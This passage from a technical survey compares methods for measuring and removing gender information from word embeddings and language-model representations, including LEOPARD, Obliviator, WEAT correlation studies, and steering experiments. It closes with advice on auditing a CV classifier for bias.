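Saillenfest and Lemberger's method, LEOPARD, appeared in July 2025. It is still a linear projection, but it chooses which dimensions to keep by minimising the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the groups. With a kernel k that is large for nearby vectors, this is

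MMD² = average k within the male group + average k within the female group − 2 × average k between the groups

If the two groups occupy the same regions, vectors are as similar across groups as within them, and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. The best version first uses LEACE to make the class means equal, then applies the new projection.

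On GloVe, this version kept 125 dimensions, and a neural network's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell to 51.8%. The vectors' correlation with human similarity ratings on WordSim-353 fell moderately, from 0.70 to 0.64. Two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, left slightly more gender information and lowered the correlation further, to 0.57 and 0.58. A linear projection can therefore keep a nonlinear classifier from reliably detecting gender, but only by removing many more directions than linear guardedness requires.

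The side effects of removing gender are easier to see in Bias in Bios, a collection of about 400,000 short online biographies labeled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. Researchers represent each biography as a vector from a language model, remove gender information from the vector, and measure how accurately newly trained classifiers predict gender and profession. Always guessing the more common gender is correct 53.5% of the time. These vectors represent texts about real people, so the results don't carry over directly to static word vectors.

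Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trained a neural network to transform such vectors in several rounds. Each round reduces the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel-based measure that, with suitable kernels, is zero only if the vectors and gender are statistically independent. It then rearranges the vectors so that information unrelated to gender is easier to preserve in the next round. Their method, Obliviator, reduced gender accuracy to chance for every nonlinear classifier they tried. The best earlier method they tested left it 8 percentage points above chance on ordinary BERT vectors and 14 points above on vectors from a BERT model further trained on professions.

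These gaps also depend heavily on the test. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiments on ordinary BERT vectors, classifier accuracy after KRaM was only about 3 points above chance. Akbari and colleagues found it was at least 8 points above chance, probably because they tried several nonlinear classifiers and reported the most accurate one.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, published in October, took a different approach to preserving information. Their conditional autoencoder has an encoder that turns a vector x into a new vector z, and a decoder that tries to reconstruct x from z and the person's gender. Training minimises

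reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(z, gender)

where λ sets how strongly to penalise any dependence on gender. Because the decoder receives gender separately, z doesn't need to contain it, but it does need to contain everything else.

The results below are for BERT vectors of the biographies. The first four rows come from Saillenfest and Lemberger, and the last three are approximate figures from Simai and colleagues.

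| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD with LEACE, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD with LEACE, 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | 56% | 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | 56% | 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | 56% | 74% |

The autoencoder preserves far more profession accuracy than Obliviator at the same gender accuracy, even when Obliviator has the profession labels to guide it. Comparisons between the two papers' rows are less reliable. LEOPARD appears to beat Obliviator here, but Simai and colleagues also tested LEOPARD and report that every method other than theirs and Obliviator either lost much more profession accuracy or left considerably more gender information. The loss of profession accuracy also depends on the language model. With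 vectors from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, the autoencoder kept 76% profession accuracy at about 57% gender accuracy, while Obliviator kept between 50% and 70%.

Simai and colleagues also prove that if reconstruction were perfect and z were completely independent of gender, no classifier could detect gender and all the other information in x would be preserved. The proof assumes that gender is independent of everything else worth keeping, which isn't true of professions. Suppose a data set has equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and 90% of the nurses and 10% of the surgeons are women. Anyone who can read the profession from a vector can then guess the person's gender with 90% accuracy. Simai and colleagues call the assumption idealised, and in a simulation they found that small departures from it did little harm. They also note that real training may not reach the ideal conditions.

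The nurse example suggests a check on any reported gender accuracy. The analyst can predict each person's profession from the new vectors and then guess the more common gender in that profession. If this rule is more accurate than the gender classifier, the classifier has missed gender information that is still in the vectors.

### Leakage within a profession

Gender can be unpredictable across a whole data set and still be predictable within part of it. For example, a coordinate might be 1 for female nurses and male surgeons, and −1 for male nurses and female surgeons. If there are 100 people in each of these four groups, the coordinate gives no information about gender across all 400 people, but among the nurses alone it identifies everyone's gender.

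Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that a classifier could fail to predict gender across a whole data set but still predict it among the biographies of nurses. In their experiments on biographies, they therefore trained each round's classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. Nonlinear methods can have the same problem. When Akbari and colleagues plotted what a nonlinear classifier had extracted from biographies treated with earlier nonlinear methods, men and women in the same profession still formed distinguishable groups, whereas the groups overlapped when the biographies were treated with Obliviator.

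This matters for a system that ranks applicants for one job, because it only compares people within a profession. Complete independence from gender would solve the problem if the vectors also encoded the profession, because a nonlinear classifier could combine the profession with any remaining gender signal, and the overall test would reveal the leakage. If the vectors don't encode the profession, the overall test can miss leakage that still affects the ranking, since the job is already known. A report of low leakage should therefore include how accurately gender can be predicted within each profession, compared with the share of the more common gender there. For static embeddings, the equivalent is to compare words within a topic.

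### What "no remaining bias" depends on

A claim that a method has removed gender depends on which classifiers the analyst tried, so the analyst should test new ones. Ravfogel and colleagues tested adversarial training, a popular alternative to projection in which a language model is trained to do its task while making a gender classifier fail. By the end of training, that classifier did little better than chance, but new classifiers recovered gender from the same model's vectors with over 99% accuracy.

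The claim also depends on the labels. Most of the GloVe experiments used words with extreme projections onto "he" minus "she", and removing the information that predicts those labels doesn't guarantee the removal of human-rated gender or other associations. R-LACE reduced a linear classifier's accuracy on the projection labels to chance by removing one direction. In the same vectors, WEAT effect sizes for first names were still about 0.8, down from between 1.57 and 1.69, and their p-values were just above 0.05.

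Finally, the result applies to a particular population of words or people. Ravfogel and colleagues caution that INLP needs training data from the same distribution as the data it will be applied to, which is hard to arrange in practice. A projection learned from common English words may not remove gender information from rare words, and one learned from online biographies may not remove it from job applications.

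After INLP was applied to GloVe, a new linear classifier could not predict which side of the "he" minus "she" direction a word had been on, when tested on the most strongly gendered of the 150,000 most common words. A small neural network could still make the same prediction 85% of the time, so the evidence does not support calling the embedding free of gender bias.

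## Linking the score to what a system does

The CV classifier that Gonen and Goldberg worry about is not given applicants' gender, but it is trained on biased past decisions. If recruiters had tended to reject applicants who listed netball, a sport played mostly by women, the classifier could learn to give lower scores to CVs containing "netball" or words with similar vectors, such as "cheerleading", even if those words all had projection scores of zero.

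Two classifiers could use the same embedding but treat women very differently because they were trained on different companies' decisions, so no score computed from the vectors alone can determine the outcome. A score could still be a useful predictor if more biased embeddings usually led to more biased systems. To test this, researchers have compared intrinsic measures, which are computed from the vectors, with extrinsic measures, which assess the behaviour of a system that uses them.

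### Correlations between WEAT and application bias

When Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues wrote *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, they knew of no earlier research confirming that less biased embeddings lead to less biased applications. They measured intrinsic bias with WEAT, which is closely related to cosine projection, so their results are relevant to projection scores, but they didn't test DirectBias or RIPA.

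One task was coreference resolution, working out whom a pronoun refers to. The WinoBias test set contains sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", and versions with the pronoun's gender switched. A system is biased if it does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype. The other task was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets, where a system is biased if it does better for some targets, such as men, than for others. In both tasks, bias was measured by gaps in precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are correct) and in recall (the share of true cases it finds).

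Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues needed embeddings with many levels of bias, so they used two methods to reduce and increase it. The first removed up to 5% of the training text. Deleting sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" reduces bias, and deleting sentences that contradict stereotypes increases it. The second, Attract-Repel, altered finished vectors by moving "she" towards "analyst" and away from "housekeeper", or the reverse. They avoided projection methods because these leave a word's neighbours largely unchanged, and they expected such methods to change the WEAT score without changing the application's behaviour. This prediction is reasonable, but their study doesn't test it.

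No correlation held across all conditions. In coreference resolution, WEAT had a moderate positive correlation with both gaps for word2vec embeddings but no significant correlation for FastText. In English hate speech detection, its correlation with the recall gap was positive for embeddings altered after training and negative for those trained on altered text. For gender in Spanish, no correlations were positive.

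Even with unaltered embeddings, changing only the embedding algorithm reversed the gender gap in the English detector's precision. With FastText vectors, precision was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women, but with word2vec vectors it was 4 points lower.

### Matching the words

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that intrinsic and extrinsic measures had often tested different biases. WEAT compared words such as "math" and "poetry", while WinoBias used occupations such as "physician" and "secretary", so an embedding could lose one stereotype and keep the other.

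They repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings and took WEAT's words from the application's test data. For WinoBias, they used its stereotyped jobs and the words "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they used words characteristic of hateful tweets and of tweets about men or women. The table gives the range of Spearman correlations for gender bias across word2vec and FastText.

| Application measure | WEAT with matched words | WEAT with standard words |
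|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.25 to 0.24 |

Matching made a large difference for WinoBias and very little for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest that this is because WinoBias, like WEAT, tests which of two words is linked to a third, whereas a tweet containing a hateful word isn't necessarily hate speech.

The hate speech results contain weak evidence of a relationship. If the vectors associate men with hateful words, the detector should flag more tweets about men, which raises recall for those tweets and lowers precision. Katô and Miyao made such predictions for gender and race. With matched words, all eight correlations with precision and recall gaps had the predicted sign, but only one was significantly different from zero.

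The WinoBias result is also limited because the researchers used the matched words to choose which vectors to alter as well as which to test. They moved job words relative to male and female words, then measured WEAT and the coreference system on the same jobs. For the standard WEAT tests, they altered words about subjects such as mathematics and art. The high correlation is good evidence that changing a job word's gender association changes how a coreference system treats that job, but weaker evidence that WEAT could rank ordinary embeddings trained on different texts.

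Even when the correlation is high, a WEAT score of zero doesn't mean the system is unbiased. When WEAT was zero, the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, still differed by about 0.1 between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences. The remaining bias may have come from the system's own training data. Katô and Miyao advise against using WEAT as a substitute for WinoBias.

### Marked attribute bias

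Coreference tests measure whether a system links genders with occupations. *Marked Attribute Bias in Natural Language Inference* (Dawkins, 2021) studies a bias that doesn't involve occupations. In natural language inference, a system decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it, or does neither. "A person prepared a meal" implies neither "He prepared a meal" nor "She prepared a meal". But a system using GloVe vectors gave a 93% probability that the sentence with "he" follows, compared with 24% for "she". It treated male as the default and female as an extra attribute that the first sentence would have to state.

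Dawkins measured the average distance between the system's three probabilities and the correct answer on thousands of such sentence pairs. Across 16 embeddings, this error had the following Pearson correlations with intrinsic measures:

| Intrinsic measure | Correlation with error |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on gender analogies | 0.091 |
| Direct bias | 0.104 |
| Clustering by gender | 0.184 |
| Recovery of gender labels by the best classifier | 0.223 |
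| GIPE | 0.432 |
| Dawkins's new measure | 0.667 |

The measures inspired by Gonen and Goldberg's critique therefore did little better than direct bias, except perhaps GIPE. But with only 16 embeddings, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% interval for direct bias is roughly −0.4 to 0.6, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate relationship.

The new measure uses several gender directions. It takes the first four principal components of the differences between 100 female and 100 male names and computes

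a₁(g₁ · w) + a₂(g₂ · w) + a₃(g₃ · w) + a₄(g₄ · w)

where gᵢ is a component and aᵢ the share of variance it explains. Dawkins chose four components because that number produced the high correlation, so the measure needs testing on other embeddings.

It also suggested a debiasing method that subtracts only the fraction aᵢ of a word's component along each gᵢ. On GN-GloVe without its gender coordinate, this method reduced the error for nouns such as "man" and "lady" by 26%, from 0.149 to 0.111. Clustering, label recovery, GIPE (0.1173 to 0.1169) and analogy accuracy hardly changed, so these four measures did not reflect the improvement.

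INLP, which repeatedly removes the directions that a linear classifier uses, can make a system treat genders equally without making its answers correct. After INLP, the system gave both "he" and "she" a probability of about 87% of following from "person". The gap between the pronouns almost disappeared, but the average error rose from 0.865 to 1.244 because the system now made the same mistake for both. INLP worked better when the second sentence named a stereotyped occupation instead of a gender. The distance between the answers for male and female occupations fell from 0.216 to 0.050, no larger than for random groupings of the occupations. Removing gender directions can therefore change a system's behaviour, but whether that improves it depends on whether the task requires information about gender.

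### When the vector depends on the sentence

Language models such as BERT compute a new vector for each occurrence of a word at every layer, so a word's projection score depends on the sentence and layer the analyst picks. Computing vectors in context could in principle reduce stereotyping. For example, in "she is a plumber", the model could adjust the vector for "plumber" to reflect that this plumber is a woman.

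Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested whether a Dutch BERT model does this. They trained the model from scratch on 508 books, about 26 million words, and saved it at intervals. For each saved version, they collected up to 200 occurrences of each word in a list of gendered pairs, such as *koning* and *koningin* ("king" and "queen"). They then trained a linear SVM to separate the male words' vectors from the female ones, and took the direction perpendicular to its boundary as the gender direction. The SVM's accuracy on held-out words levelled off just above 92% once the BERT model had made about 20 passes through the books.

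They then wrote sentences such as *De vrouw is een loodgieter* ("The woman is a plumber") and projected the profession's final-layer vector onto the gender direction. They counted the score as correct if its sign matched the gender of the subject. It was correct for 82.5% of sentences that fitted the stereotype and 43.7% of those that didn't. When the subject was a woman in a profession with more men than women, the score was correct for 83% of nouns with a feminine ending, like *directrice*, and 9% of unmarked nouns, like *directeur*. Dutch speakers use the unmarked forms for women as well as men.

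Rearranging the results for unmarked nouns shows how little the subject mattered:

| Profession | Scored male after a male subject | Scored male after a female subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | 93% | 91% |
| Mostly women | 40% | 40% |

The subject's gender rarely changed the sign of the score. The scores may still have shifted without crossing zero, which comparing average scores would show. Zero may also be the wrong dividing line, because the SVM's boundary includes a constant that the projection score leaves out.

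These results don't show what the model would do with the cue. Klein and colleagues note that they measured representations, not performance on any task. The vector for *vrouw* ("woman") may well contain the subject's gender, and the model could use that vector when it predicts a later pronoun, whatever the vector for "plumber" contains.

Output probabilities are a more direct test. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) had BERT and similar models fill in a missing gendered word in sentences about professions, and computed a bias score from the probabilities. Further training on gender-balanced text reduced BERT's score for "he" and "she" from 1.27 to 0.08.

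### Reading a gender direction and removing it

With a language model, researchers can also edit the vectors while the model runs and see whether its output changes. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, did this with eight large language models. They asked each model to name the gender indicated in a sentence and calculated the probability of a female answer minus that of a male answer. To find a gender direction, they subtracted the average vector for neutral prompts from each of the model's internal vectors, then averaged the results separately for prompts with female and male answers, giving more weight to stronger answers. The direction is the difference between the two averages.

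On new prompts, the projection onto this direction correlated with the models' answers at 0.85 to 0.98, partly because the researchers derived the direction from answers to the same kind of question. They then removed each vector's component along the direction at one layer. The table shows the typical size of the gap between female and male answers for four of the models.

| Model | Correlation of projection with answers | Gap before removal | Gap after removal |
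|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

Mistral-Nemo and Llama-3.1 started with the same correlation and the same gap, yet removal nearly eliminated the gap in one and only halved it in the other. This is a counterexample to Cyberey and colleagues' claim that the correlation is a good indicator of how well removal will work.

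The gap is also a questionable measure of bias. Roughly half the sentences kept words that state the person's gender, so a female or male answer was often correct. A gap of 0.02 means Mistral-Nemo had largely stopped favouring either answer, even where the sentence made the gender clear.

The direction transferred imperfectly to other tasks. When Qwen-1.8B completed sentences with a pronoun, the projection correlated at 0.82 with the model's preference, but its zero point was wrong, so most sentences scored as female, including many for which the model preferred "he". Removing the component along the direction therefore didn't correct those sentences enough. The method worked better after the researchers subtracted the average vector for this kind of sentence and removed 1.5 times the component.

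The closest test of the CV example is *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), which used language models to select candidates for interview. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates by race and gender. Editing race and gender directions inside the models reduced the differences to below 2.5%, and usually below 1%. The directions came from a simple synthetic data set, so the reduction is good evidence that they affected decisions beyond the examples used to find them.

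By contrast, a study of recommendations found only a weak link between changes in a model's internal vectors and changes in its output. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) had six language models recommend books, films or games to users with identical histories, changing only a cue such as "The user is a woman". They measured how much the cue changed the models' internal vectors and their ranked recommendations. For gender, the correlation between the two changes averaged 0.065 to 0.12 across the models, depending on the type of product.

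Lu and colleagues then removed the gender direction from five layers of two Qwen models. When Qwen3-32B recommended films, the internal difference between male and female users fell almost eightfold, but the difference between their lists rose from 0.36 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference also rose in both gender tests of the smaller model, from 0.40 to 0.50 for films and from 0.38 to 0.59 for books. They report increases in three other conditions, but they estimated those instead of measuring them.

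Gender may still have affected the recommendations through other directions or layers, or the edit may have damaged the models and made their lists less stable in general. Removing a random direction of similar size would help distinguish these explanations.

### Why readable and used are different

Suppose a model scores job applicants as 2a + b. The coordinates a and b, and a third coordinate c, are each 1 for men and −1 for women. Men score 3 and women −3, a gap of 6. A classifier could predict gender perfectly from any one of the three coordinates. Removing c leaves the gap at 6 because the model doesn't use it. Removing a reduces the gap to 2, so the model does use a, but the remaining gap comes from b.

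Something like c seems to exist in real models. *It's How You Ask* (2026) examined messages to Llama-3.2-3B that ended with a male or female name. A linear classifier identified the name's gender from the model's vectors with 71.7% accuracy, but the names did not affect the model's answers. Gender-associated writing style, which was readable with 98.8% accuracy, did affect them. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a similar result unrelated to gender. Gemma's vectors contained a readable signal of whether earlier gains or losses had been realised, but moving the vectors along the signal's direction didn't reliably change the model's choices about risk.

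When an edit has no effect, the analyst may have picked the wrong direction. Training a classifier to predict gender does not favor a over c, since both predict it perfectly. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studied this problem with people's birth years in Llama-2-7B, because earlier research had found a birth-year direction that changes the model's answers. If editing along a classifier's direction does not change the answers, that direction must be the wrong one, since one that works exists.

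A successful edit can also mislead. If *a* encoded years of experience as well as gender, removing it would change applicants' scores for reasons unrelated to gender. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) lists selectivity as a concern about such interventions, along with effectiveness and faithfulness.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) studies a model that ranks documents for a search query. Editing certain late components, called attention heads, along a gender direction made the model favour female or male versions of documents, depending on the sign of the edit. But those heads also help match the query's words to the document, so the edit might change rankings partly by affecting that matching. When the researchers edited the model's input embeddings instead, the difference between male and female versions shrank with either sign. A result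 from one part of a model may therefore not hold in another.

### Measuring harm in use

To find out whether a CV classifier disadvantages women, an analyst has to test the classifier, and the right test depends on what information it receives. If it receives names, the analyst can submit the same CV under a man's and a woman's name. If it receives no names or other direct signs of gender, this test will always show no difference, even if the classifier gives lower scores to CVs that mention netball.

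To test a classifier of that kind, the analyst needs real applicants whose gender is known and an independent judgement of who was qualified. Past hiring decisions can't serve as that judgement, because a classifier that copied biased decisions perfectly would appear to make no mistakes. The analyst can then compare recall for women and men. If the classifier accepts 60 of 100 qualified women and 75 of 100 qualified men, the gap is 15 points, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 28. Replacing netball with a sport played mostly by men, and changing nothing else in the CV, would show whether that cue contributes to the gap.

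The test should also resemble actual use. In the interview study, simple instructions to avoid bias worked in controlled tests but failed once the prompts included realistic details. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues acknowledge that testing whole systems may seem like a lot of work, but say that finding a combination of words, embedding and task for which an intrinsic measure is predictive may take just as much.

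Intrinsic measures are more useful when the text itself is the subject. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT a good way to examine bias in human writing, and the same argument applies to projection. A historian studying how American writers associated occupations with gender in 1910 doesn't need the scores to predict how software behaves, but still needs to check the effects of word frequency and the choice of base pairs. Someone building a system can use high scores to help choose words for a behavioural test, but a low score doesn't justify leaving a word out.
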